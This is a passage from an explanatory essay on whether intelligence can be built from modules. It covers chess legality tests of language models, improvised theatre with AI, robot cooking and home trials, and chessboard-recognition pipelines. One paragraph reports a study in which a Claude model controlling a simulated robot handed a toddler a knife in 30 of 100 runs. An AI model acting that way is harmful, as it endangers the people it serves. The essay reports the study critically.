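A model may make few illegal moves in ordinary games without having learned the rules, because many of the positions are familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The unusual positions came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the scattered positions, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The table shows how often each system proposed an illegal move, with the language models on their lowest reasoning settings.

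| System | Familiar | Unusual | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero (a chess engine) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bishop moves the same way in all three kinds of position, so a system that had learned the rules shouldn't get worse at following them. Notation explains some of the effect for Claude. The count of illegal moves includes answers that the researchers' software couldn't read as moves, and these made up nearly half of Claude's total. Gemini gave hardly any such answers. More reasoning also helps a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5, an older model, made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned at moderate effort, though it used about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) for each scattered position, compared with 3,400 for a familiar one. Even then, its moves in scattered positions each lost an average of three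 pawns' worth of advantage.

Human experts have a related weakness. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a chess master can put most of the pieces back from memory, and a beginner can't. When William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the experiment in 1973 with randomly placed pieces, the masters' advantage largely disappeared, according to *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026). Other research found that experts playing blindfold lost track of the pieces when the moves were random. The usual explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, and random positions contain few of them.

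Kilov uses such findings to argue that human expertise is narrower than it looks. But the masters in Chase and Simon's experiment lost only their superior memory, and presumably still knew how the pieces move. Pleiss and colleagues make a similar point and regard illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because weaker play in scattered positions may just mean that those positions are harder to play well. People seem to keep their knowledge of the rules separate from their experience of playing, much as a chess engine has a separate component for legal moves. The language models Pleiss and colleagues tested apparently didn't, at least when they answered without much reasoning.

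An obvious remedy is to connect a language model to an engine. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with the system Queen, which joins the neural network from a version of Leela to a small language model. New connecting layers pass the network's internal representation of the position to the language model. The researchers trained these layers on questions about where each piece stands, which captures are possible, and what the board will look like several moves later. They then improved Queen's play over seven rounds. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its candidate moves, a second language model combined the analyses into one explanation, and the researchers trained Queen on the result.

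Queen reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same site and far above every general model tested. It needed both the chess network and the training on questions. An early version with both had a rating of 1782, but removing either one lowered its rating to 514, the same as a model that lost every game. The connecting layers have about 470 million adjustable numbers, nearly twice the chess network's 240 million.

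Queen can also explain its moves, which brings it closer to what a dinner host would need, but it plays better than it explains. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each system used chess ideas in its explanations, giving Queen 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but it also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than Queen.

### What an improviser has to do

Suppose the visitor picks up the pan of burned sauce, looks into it and says, "Captain, we've struck oil." The host has about a second to respond.

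It first has to hear the words over the extractor fan. Then it has to work out that nobody has found oil, that the host is now a captain, and that the kitchen has become a ship or possibly a drilling platform. The visitor may also be trying to make the host feel better about the sauce. Improvisers call a contribution like this an offer, and beginners learn to accept it and add something, a habit called "yes, and". Replying "Then we can finally afford dinner" would do this, whereas "That is not oil" would end the game, even though it is true.

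The host has to reply quickly, since a good line delivered three seconds late can work less well than a weak one delivered immediately. If the visitor looks blank, perhaps because the remark was really about how greasy the pan was, the host has to notice and recover, ideally by making the misunderstanding part of the joke.

A designer could build a module for each of these jobs, but the modules would be very unlike the parts of a chess engine. The legal-move component needs no information about openings, opponents or anything outside the game. The part that works out what the visitor means needs language, the history of the evening, some idea of what people find embarrassing, and a reason to care. Even deciding when to stop joking requires checking whether there is a real fire.

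Some games lie between chess and improvisation. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) introduced new contests for language models by noting, "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." One of them is Werewolf, a party game in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 models noticed when a player's votes didn't match the player's public claims, so language models can do part of what is needed to infer others' intentions. Unlike improvisation, though, Werewolf has a winning condition, and in the version that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, a software moderator runs the discussion. A model that repeatedly fails to give a readable answer forfeits its turn, whereas an actor who does that on stage leaves a silence that somebody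 else must fill.

### Machines on stage

Kory Mathewson and Piotr Mirowski, both AI researchers and improvisers, began performing with language programs for paying audiences when such programs were still poor. *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2017) reports on 30 performances to almost 3,000 people in total. The pair developed theatrical games that mixed human and AI actors, and then a whole show that worked as a Turing test, in which the audience has to judge whether it is dealing with a person or a machine.

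They started from the theatrical wisdom that the best improvisers can make any partner look talented. A machine can therefore look good on stage whatever its own ability, which makes a performance a poor test of it. If the program produces a strange line and the human actor turns it into a confession of love, the audience sees a good scene. Measuring the machine's contribution would require comparing scenes in which the same actors work with lines from different sources.

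For their next experiment, described in *Improbotics*, Mathewson and Mirowski (2018) used a neural network trained on film subtitles to generate lines for some of the human actors. These actors received the lines through an earpiece and supplied the voice, movement and expression themselves. Both the audience and the performers had to guess which actors were speaking the machine's lines. Human-written lines were shorter and more positive than the machine's, with easier words and more spelling mistakes. Rehearsal made the cast more proficient and gave them more control over events.

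The program supplied the words, and the actors did nearly everything else on the list. They inferred what their partners meant, timed the line, made it fit, and rescued the scene when it didn't. Rehearsal improved the actors' part. A supporter of modules might reply that the experiment isolated one working part, a generator of lines, and that others could follow. That seems fair, though lines are the part a human improviser can most easily do without, since scenes with no words are quite common.

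Much better language models haven't entirely changed the division. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems for live performance, describes shows in which the machine generates slides for actors to present without preparation, or helps write scripts that set the scene for improvisers. *Plays by Bots*, which Rapid Fire Theatre in Edmonton has staged since 2022, is the second kind. The review acknowledges that in such shows the AI is a writing tool and audiences mostly judge the humans. Some performances do give the machine a live part, including one in 2021 with an AI narrator, a role that allows pauses.

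### Keeping time

People in conversation usually leave a gap of only about a fifth of a second between turns. Planning even a short sentence takes longer than that, so they must start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, which means predicting how that person's sentence will end. Musicians have even less time, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second between two players is enough to make a fast rhythm drag.

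Google's Magenta RealTime, a music model released in 2025, generates sound continuously in two-second blocks, each based on the previous ten seconds and a description of the style. The player can change the style while the music plays, but doesn't hear the change until a later block. This is fast enough to steer a long electronic piece, but much too slow to respond to a drummer.

*ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with delay through prediction, which human bands also rely on. The system accompanies a melody with chords and shows the human musician, on a screen, the chords it plans to play next. The experienced musicians who tried it found the sessions enjoyable and musically interesting. The method works as long as the musician plays roughly what the system predicted. When the musician does something surprising, which is much of the point of improvising, the system has to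 drop its plan and again reacts late.

To come in on time, a timing module must therefore predict the other player, which a simple clock attached to the output can't do. This prediction requires much of the musical knowledge in the rest of the improviser.

### The wrong tool for the job

People also improvise with objects. If the host has to roll out pastry and has no rolling pin, it can use a wine bottle, which is round, hard, smooth and about the right size. A module that stores the proper use of each tool would not include this use, because its entry for the bottle would be about wine. The designer could add "can roll pastry" to the entry, but the bottle can also prop open a window, hold a candle or weigh down napkins, and the list has no obvious end. The host would do better to know about shapes and materials and work out the uses when it needs them, while also taking into account that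 this bottle is the visitor's present.

In the bananas puzzle that Brooks discussed, a researcher did the improvising before the program started, by deciding that the relevant fact about chairs was that a person can stand on them.

Expertise can make this harder. Kilov describes experiments in which chess players solved four puzzles with the same pattern, then got a fifth that could be solved the same way but also had a better solution. The experts used the familiar pattern and missed the better move, while less experienced players found it. Psychologists have also found that people who have just used a box as a container can fail to think of it as a shelf. An excellent skill module might have this problem more than a mediocre one.

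Language models have read about many ways of using everyday objects such as bottles, so they can suggest uses that a list of proper uses would leave out. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested people and models on more than 1,600 practical problems that call for unusual uses of ordinary objects. The models attempted a wider range of problems than any one person could, but they often proposed things that were physically impossible. Models have become much better at reasoning in general since then, but this kind of error is still worth knowing about, because a model can easily suggest something in text that would go wrong when a robot tried it, such as rolling pastry with a bottle that could break.

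### An olive for a pawn

Chess was easy to specify because players had agreed, centuries before computers, to ignore almost everything about the pieces except which squares they are on. That doesn't make chess simple, since it occupied AI researchers for decades, or improvisation mysterious. The critics claim that every skill needs perception and common sense. A chess engine needs neither, but a robot that plays chess with visitors needs both, because it has to do all the work that people normally do around the board.

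People can also narrow improvisation by adding rules. In one common theatre game, each line must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and a program could check that rule perfectly. Mathewson and Mirowski's shows used special scene structures to limit the task, much as a factory fences off a robot. But a scene can follow the alphabet rule and still be bad, whereas a chess player who checkmates the king within the rules has won. To specify improvisation fully, a designer has to say what makes a response good on a particular evening, and that involves most of the rest of the mind.

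Chess and improvisation aren't separate at the dinner. If a pawn is missing, the visitor may put an olive on its square and keep playing, and most human opponents would accept this without comment. The chess engine is unaffected, because it only receives a line of text in which a pawn is a letter. Some other part of the host has to recognize that the olive on the board is now a pawn and shouldn't be served.

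## Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose the visitor enjoyed the evening and asks the host to cook next time, at the visitor's flat. The menu is fried trout with rice and an avocado salad. Many adults could make this meal in a kitchen they had never seen.

The cook first has to find a pan, which is in the oven, and the rice, which is behind the cat food. Only one avocado is ripe, and the cook has to squeeze them to find out which. The trout is slippery when raw and falls apart when cooked, so it needs a different grip each time. The rice takes about twelve minutes and the fish about six, so the cook starts the rice first, but these times are guesses because the hob is hotter than the one at home. There is no lemon, but there is vinegar. Then a three-year-old comes in to see what smells so good and reaches for the handle of the pan. A human cook turns the handle inwards and moves the child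 away, probably without thinking of either as part of the recipe.

### A kitchen built around the robot

Robot baristas avoid nearly all of these problems because somebody arranged the kitchen for them. In 2024, the start-up Artly had robots working at ten locations in the Pacific Northwest and New York (Fortune, 2024). The company attached motion sensors to its resident barista and recorded how he made each drink, from packing the coffee grounds to pouring the latte art.

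Recorded movements are useful only if the milk is where it was during the recording. In a kiosk it nearly always is, since the designer chose the counter, the coffee machine and the cups, and the customers stay on the other side. People do the remaining work. Fortune (2023) reported that the operator of ADAM, a robot barista in New York, planned to keep a handful of employees to help customers with things a fixed robot couldn't do, and more to make the food.

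Start-ups were still opening new kiosks in 2026, as Brown and Dearing (2026) report in *Which Mass. cafe has the best robot barista?* A kiosk passes a version of Brooks's test, since it serves real customers every day. But it depends on its own built-in kitchen, so it couldn't work in the visitor's flat unless that kitchen was moved there too.

### How a vision-language-action model works

The alternative is a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most recent attempts use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes VLAs as more autonomous and efficient than the pipelines of separate modules that older robots used.

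*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model controls a robot that has two arms with simple grippers, a wheeled base and four cameras, including one on each wrist. If a person tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model uses the camera images to choose a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then outputs 50 motor commands, enough for one second of movement. Each command sets target positions for the arms and grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the base. The model then takes in new images and outputs more commands, choosing a new subtask from time to time. No separate program plans the path of the arm or checks for collisions.

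The model divides the decision into two factors:

P(subtask, movement | view, instruction) = P(subtask | view, instruction) × P(movement | view, subtask)

The view consists of the camera images and the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. The last factor does not include the original instruction, so the step that moves the arm uses the words "pick up the plate" without information about whether the plate is going to the sink or to a guest.

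English phrases serve as an interface here, although McDermott made fun of designers who expected modules to communicate in English. The phrases work because the same network learned both to produce them and to act on them. Other interfaces can work too. In Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, a slower network passes its plans, as numbers that no person needs to read, to a faster one, which adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

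### Learning from other people's hands

Robots learn to pick up plates from human demonstrations rather than handwritten rules. People steer the robots through chores by remote control, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to what the person did, given what the cameras showed. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee.

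Physical Intelligence trained its model partly on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including robot arms fixed to tables, laboratory tasks such as folding shirts, and pictures from the web with captions or questions. The model was clearly worse at household chores when the data from other robots was left out, and leaving out the web data made it worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel or a grill lighter. In the second stage, people also talked the robot through chores one subtask at a time, which taught the model which subtask to choose next.

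Imitation runs into trouble when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the recordings reach round the left of a hot pan to get the salt and half reach round the right, the average movement goes straight through the pan. Black and colleagues deal with this by training the model to remove noise. A program blends a recorded movement with random numbers,

blend = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise,

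where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. In use, it starts with pure noise and corrects it in ten small steps. Different starting noise can lead round different sides of the pan, and the robot doesn't have to take the average.

### Trials in strangers' homes

Companies have tested several of these robots in homes that did not appear in their training data. The table compares three such tests.

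| Model | Homes | Tasks and trials | What counted as success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (2025) | 3 | Dishes into sink, items into drawer, laundry into basket; 10 trials per task | Share of steps completed | One general instruction |
| π0.7 (2026) | 4 kitchens, 2 bedrooms | 14 sequences of tidying, cleaning and using furniture | Share of instructions followed | 3 to 6 instructions per sequence |
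| Helix 2.5 (2026) | 30 | Tidy living room, fold towels, make bed; 420 trials in all | Whole task completed | Any safety intervention counted as failure |

The robots running π0.5 succeeded fairly consistently in all three homes, on chores that mostly took two to five minutes. They had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that their own arms hid from their cameras. While putting things away, they sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

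The scoring was generous. In the sink test, the robot got one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would have scored 50%.

Black and colleagues also trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, so being in an unfamiliar room was hardly a disadvantage for these chores.

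In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a successor that comes closer to cooking. It can make espresso, peel vegetables and slice a courgette. One general model roughly matches versions that the company had specialised for single tasks. The training data included both good and bad attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. A second network can also give the robot a visual goal by generating images of what its cameras should see a few seconds later.

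Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or for familiar tasks on a different robot. Ai and colleagues warn that with so much varied data, it is hard to know which tasks are really new. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This suggests that a robot gets better at one chore partly by learning many others, which complicates the skill-module plan.

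π0.7 failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the job had too many stages. A person could coach it through them with instructions like "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". A model trained on these coaching sessions to choose the steps itself did roughly as well as the human coach. However, the robot only had to load the air fryer.

### Thirty homes and no partial credit

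In September 2026, Figure ran the largest of the three tests, trying Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives the result as 237 successes in 420 trials (56%) and describes the evaluation as blind.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained a single network on Index, a large collection of recorded human behaviour, and adapted it to the three chores with data from other places.

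The recordings helped a great deal: without Index, the success rate was only 9%. But the model without them had started from random settings, so this does not show how the robot compares with its best rival.

In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees a substantial gap between results like these and dependable housework. Some arithmetic supports this. If the three chores succeeded independently at 56% each, the robot would complete all of them in about 18% of homes. Even with 90% success at each step, a ten-step dinner would go right only about 35% of the time, unless the robot could notice and correct its mistakes.

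Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports a higher success rate, 91% in unfamiliar real interiors, for Apple's HALO, a system trained in 1,000 virtual homes. But each company tested its own robot on tasks it chose, so we can't use these percentages to rank the robots.

### Films of robots making breakfast

Filmed demonstrations are weaker evidence, since they show only that a robot did something at least once. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes how, in a model apartment in Wuhan, a robot called SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The first 100 of these robots have also gone into household testing, which could eventually provide better evidence. In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), the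 makers of another robot say it can chop vegetables, but this doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the 30 homes, which is much more useful than a short clip. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the robot failed to grasp the last item on a living-room floor and tried again from another angle, that a person handed it the basket, and that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

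Start-ups have also begun testing humanoid robots as cleaners in people's homes, though the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider use to take years.

### What the trout adds

None of the three home tests in the table involved cooking, but they suggest that robots are getting better at finding things and handling soft materials. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that its robot folds towels without building an explicit model of each one, because such models are brittle for things that change shape so much. A crumpled towel or half a trout has no description as convenient as the square a chess piece occupies, so a designer who insisted on a readable interface between seeing and grasping would have to invent one.

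π0.5 has limited means of judging whether food is cooked or ripe. Its inputs are images and the state of the robot's body, so it can't smell rice burning or hear that the oil is too hot. It might learn something about an avocado's ripeness from how far the gripper closes, but squeezing may damage the avocado. Figure has added cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. More sensors would help only if somebody also collected examples of their readings for good and bad food.

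Timing looks easier because a kitchen timer can count the minutes, but the cook still has to decide what to time and what to do if two things are ready at once. For each camera, π0.7 uses up to six past images, taken a second apart. Those few seconds help it keep track of an object it has just moved, but rice takes twelve minutes, so the robot needs some other record of when the rice started cooking. Missing ingredients may be the easiest part, because language models are trained on many recipes and can suggest substitutes such as vinegar.

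### Coffee in a stranger's house

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test similar to the visitor's dinner, but without the food. A robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients it needs, and make a cup of coffee, according to an online forecasting question about whether any robot will pass the test before 2029. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) traces the idea to 2007, when Wozniak predicted that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee.

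The test is harder than it sounds because households make coffee in different ways, and a robot barista built for one set of equipment would fail in a home that uses another. One household has a jar of instant coffee, another has a capsule machine, and a third has beans and a hand grinder.

No robot appears to have passed the test by early December 2026, although different robots have done most of its parts. Figure's robots have worked in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's robots can make espresso, a task in their training data. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen. Smith (2025) reported that it looks for a mug and works out how to open unfamiliar drawers. However, it is a single robotic arm, so it would need help getting into the house.

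Critics of the modular plan would recognise this situation, in which each part exists somewhere but nobody has the whole system. It is still reasonable to expect a pass fairly soon, and the forecast on the question was a 56% chance of one before 2029. Making one cup of coffee in one house would satisfy the wording, but it would be another demonstration. A more useful version would require success in, say, nine houses out of ten.

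### Why a towel is harder than a backflip

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Moravec explained this by the same evolutionary history that made Brooks optimistic. Sight and movement evolved so long ago that people use them without noticing how much work they involve, but people find abstract reasoning difficult partly because they aren't very good at it.

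The observation has held up well. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots, harder than a backflip. Most people can't do a backflip, so the tasks that are easier for robots than for people aren't only mental ones. A backflip on a clear floor is much the same every time, whereas a towel hardly ever lands in the same shape twice. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.5* (2025) similarly argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is coping with new places and objects, more than agility. Chess and improvisation, which need little strength, differ in the same way.

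Recent results weaken the idea that everyday skills are out of reach, and they suggest that a lack of data also slowed progress. People had written down a vast amount of their reasoning before anyone trained a language model, but almost nobody had recorded their hands folding laundry. Companies now have to buy those recordings. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. The rise from 9% to 56% suggests that missing data explains a good deal of the difficulty.

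That probably isn't the whole explanation. A child can learn to fold a towel by watching a parent a few times, without anything like a billion dollars' worth of video. Evolution may have given the child something that robots have to get from data. If so, Moravec was right about the cause, even though the gap is closing.

### Does a mind need hands?

A defender of the modular mind could object that none of this matters, because a sapient mind doesn't need hands. This seems right, since a chef who loses the use of both arms can still reason as well as before and run a kitchen. But knowing how to cook, directing a cook, and cooking are separate abilities, and a machine with one may lack the others.

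Language models can already explain how to fry a trout. How much harder it is to direct the frying depends on the cook. An experienced human needs only to be told "fry the trout" and will notice without being told that the oil is smoking. A robot may need to be told every step by someone who can see what is happening and knows what the robot can do.

Black and colleagues tested this by having the language model GPT-4, a human expert and π0.5 itself each choose subtasks for the same robot. GPT-4, choosing from a list of common subtasks, did worst. The human expert did better, and π0.5 did slightly better still. The human surely knew more about kitchens, but π0.5's training on what the robot did in them apparently mattered more.

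General models have become much better at this since GPT-4. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra, which was not built specifically for robots, beat leading vision-language-action models at handling objects.

Their own experiments, however, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood what was around them, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real kitchens. Still, a model that gives sensible advice about toddlers and knives may fail to apply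 it when it has to work out for itself which object is the knife and who is asking for it.

So a sapient machine could do without hands, but to use its judgement in a particular kitchen it needs a way to find out what is happening there. It might not need a camera. Somebody could direct the visitor's dinner quite well by telephone, asking whether the rice is still hard, what the oil sounds like and, before anyone turns on the hob, where the child is.

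## Joining modules into one system

Even if engineers had finished every box on the dinner host's diagram, so that one module played good chess, another could cook and a third was funny, they would still have to connect the modules. The difficulty depends mostly on how much information each module needs about the others' work.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the best-known argument for building complicated things out of parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes groups of ten pieces that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When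 he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch without a call about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 groups for each watch, but he finishes a group without a call about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

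An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000, because Simon compared the work lost in each interruption and left out the work in the groups that Hora finished. Tempus has to add about 2.3 million pieces for every watch he completes, and Hora about 1,170. At a minute per piece, Hora needs about 20 hours and Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work.

Simon was mainly interested in evolution, and warned against taking the number seriously in that context. He argued that complicated things arise much faster if there are stable stages along the way. For an engineer, a stable stage is a module that already works and keeps working while people work on other parts. Brooks built his robots this way, one working layer at a time.

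Simon also used the term "nearly decomposable" for systems that separate into parts well enough to study. The interactions within each part are strong, and those between parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples was heat in a building. Warm and cool air in the same room mix quickly, but heat passes slowly through the walls. To predict a room's temperature over a few minutes, you can ignore the other rooms. Over a day, you need to know roughly how warm they are, but not where their radiators are.

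The dinner is partly like this. The chess game affects the sauce mainly through the time it has taken, so a cooking module could manage with a clock and an estimate of when the game will end. But when the visitor replaces a missing pawn with an olive, the cook needs to know about that particular olive. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it a little optimistic to expect connections that cut across the parts to be unimportant. These connections are nonlinear, so a small one can have a large effect, and it is generally hard to predict which ones will.

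### Sixty-four squares

Interruptions are a reason to use modules, but very similar arithmetic applies to mistakes, and there it counts against long chains of modules. If a chain has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability

pⁿ,

provided that the errors are independent and nothing repairs them.

If the camera that reads the chessboard identifies each square correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets all 64 right with probability 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. A game in which each player makes 40 moves has 80 positions to read, and the chance of reading all of them correctly is about 0.6%. To get through 99% of such games without an error, the camera could misread only about two squares in a million.

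Researchers have measured accuracy both per square and for whole boards. *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) describes Chesscog, a pipeline that finds the board, decides which squares are occupied and then identifies the pieces. *End-to-End Chess Recognition* (Masouris and van Gemert, 2023) describes a single network trained to go straight from the photograph to the position. Two later systems, described in *CVChess* (Abeykoon, Kasundra and colleagues, 2025) and *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026), have separate parts like Chesscog. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to the accuracy per square.

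| System | Images | Squares correct | Boards correct, by the formula | Boards correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govind and Arandjelović | Computer-generated | 99.57% | 76% | 76.6% |
| Wölflein and Arandjelović | Computer-generated | 99.77% | 86% | 93.9% |
| Abeykoon and colleagues | Real photographs | 98.93% | 50% | 64.0% |
| Masouris and van Gemert | Real photographs | 94.69% | 3% | 15.3% |

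The formula, which assumes independent errors, is nearly exact for one system and too pessimistic for the others, presumably because their errors cluster. A low camera angle or a bad shadow causes errors on several squares in the same picture without affecting other pictures. Even so, the best system in the table gets about one board in sixteen wrong, which is still too many for the robot.

### Using chess to see

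A chess robot can read the board much more accurately if it keeps track of the game. A known position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so the program only has to choose which of the resulting boards best matches the camera image. Those boards nearly always differ on at least two squares, so misreading a single square hardly ever makes the wrong board the best match.

If the program can repair every board with one misread square, a camera with 99.9% accuracy per square is enough to get the right position 99.8% of the time. The chance of following all 80 positions rises from 0.6% to about 86% with the same camera, because the program uses the rules for how chess pieces move to correct misread squares.

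Early chess robots relied on this even more heavily. Chess pieces look similar from above, so many robots detected only whether each square held a white piece, a black piece or nothing, and identified the pieces from the previous position. Masouris and van Gemert point out that these systems could detect only valid moves, and that if they got one move wrong, every later position was wrong too.

Dinner guests can move pieces in many ways that aren't legal moves. If a visitor's sleeve pushes a bishop onto the next square along the row, no legal move explains the change, because bishops move diagonally. The program has to conclude that the bishop stayed where it was or that the visitor did something else. It also can't represent a guest taking back a bad move. However, it will correctly treat an olive on a pawn's square as a pawn, without representing the olive itself.

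Even systems that work from a single photograph use some knowledge of chess. Govind and Arandjelović limit each side to one king, one queen and eight pawns, and keep only the detections with the highest confidence scores within those limits. In one version of their program, this raised the share of detected pieces identified correctly from 91% to 97%. But a player who gets a pawn to the far side of the board can exchange it for a second queen, and the program would then delete one of the queens. Czyzewski, Laskowski and Wasik (2017), in *Chessboard and chess piece recognition with the support of neural networks*, went further and used a chess engine to work out which arrangements of pieces were most likely. This presumably helps most when the players are good, since beginners can reach very unlikely positions.

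These methods make vision less encapsulated. A module is encapsulated if it can't use information held elsewhere in the system while it works. Human vision is partly encapsulated, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them. An encapsulated camera makes more mistakes, but it can report a bishop on a square that the bishop couldn't legally have reached. A designer could keep two readings, one made with knowledge of chess and one without, and treat a disagreement as a sign that something outside the game has happened. Another part of the host would then have to find out what happened.

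*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes building such help into perception generally. Separate modules would handle sight, sound and language and exchange information through a shared representation, while higher levels would send predictions back down. For example, a prediction that speech will be in a particular language could bias the hearing module towards that language. The paper presents a design but no working system, and its one experiment examined features inside a language model.

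Luthra also expects that engineers could train each module independently, and that a failure in one would not destabilise the rest. All of this is hard to achieve at once, because if the hearing module uses expectations from the language module, a fault in the language module can change what the machine hears.

### What gets lost on the way

An interface passes on only what its designer thought the next module would need. Govind and Arandjelović found a simple example in an early version of their own system. One stage drew a box around the chessboard, and the next looked for the board's corners inside the box. Sometimes the box was slightly too small and cut off a corner. The corner was clear in the photograph, but the second stage could not place a point outside the box, so it marked a spot near another corner. Govind and Arandjelović fixed this by having the system look for eight points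 along the edges of the board, any four of which are enough to work out its position.

A mistake early in a pipeline can spoil every later step. On computer-generated images, the Chesscog pipeline always found the chessboard and got 93.9% of positions entirely right, while the single network that Masouris and van Gemert trained got 39.8%. On real photographs taken from many angles, Chesscog found the board in only 34% of cases and got 2.3% of positions entirely right, while the single network got 15.3%. The single network also did better on the photographs in which Chesscog had found the board, so failing to find the board explains only part of Chesscog's lower score.

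Two years later, Abeykoon and colleagues used the same collection of photographs and got 64% of boards right with a pipeline, which weakened the apparent case for end-to-end training (training one network from raw input to final output without hand-designed parts in between). They left out about a sixth of the photographs because the program couldn't find the board in them. Counting those as failures gives about 54%. They credited the result to their step for straightening the picture. When they photographed a different chess set with a different phone, accuracy per square fell from 98.9% to 65.2%, so neither approach had dealt with the visitor's own board.

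A module can preserve more information by passing on several possible answers instead of one. Govind and Arandjelović's piece detector reports several guesses for the same piece, each with a confidence score, and their system chooses between them only after another component has located the squares. If the detector had reported only its top guess, it might have discarded the right answer. The host's vision module could likewise report "bishop, 60%; pawn, 35%; olive, 5%".

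The extra information has a drawback, because the next module comes to depend on it. If that module has learned that a 60% confidence score from this camera usually means a bishop, it may make mistakes when somebody installs a camera with better-calibrated scores.

### Changing one part

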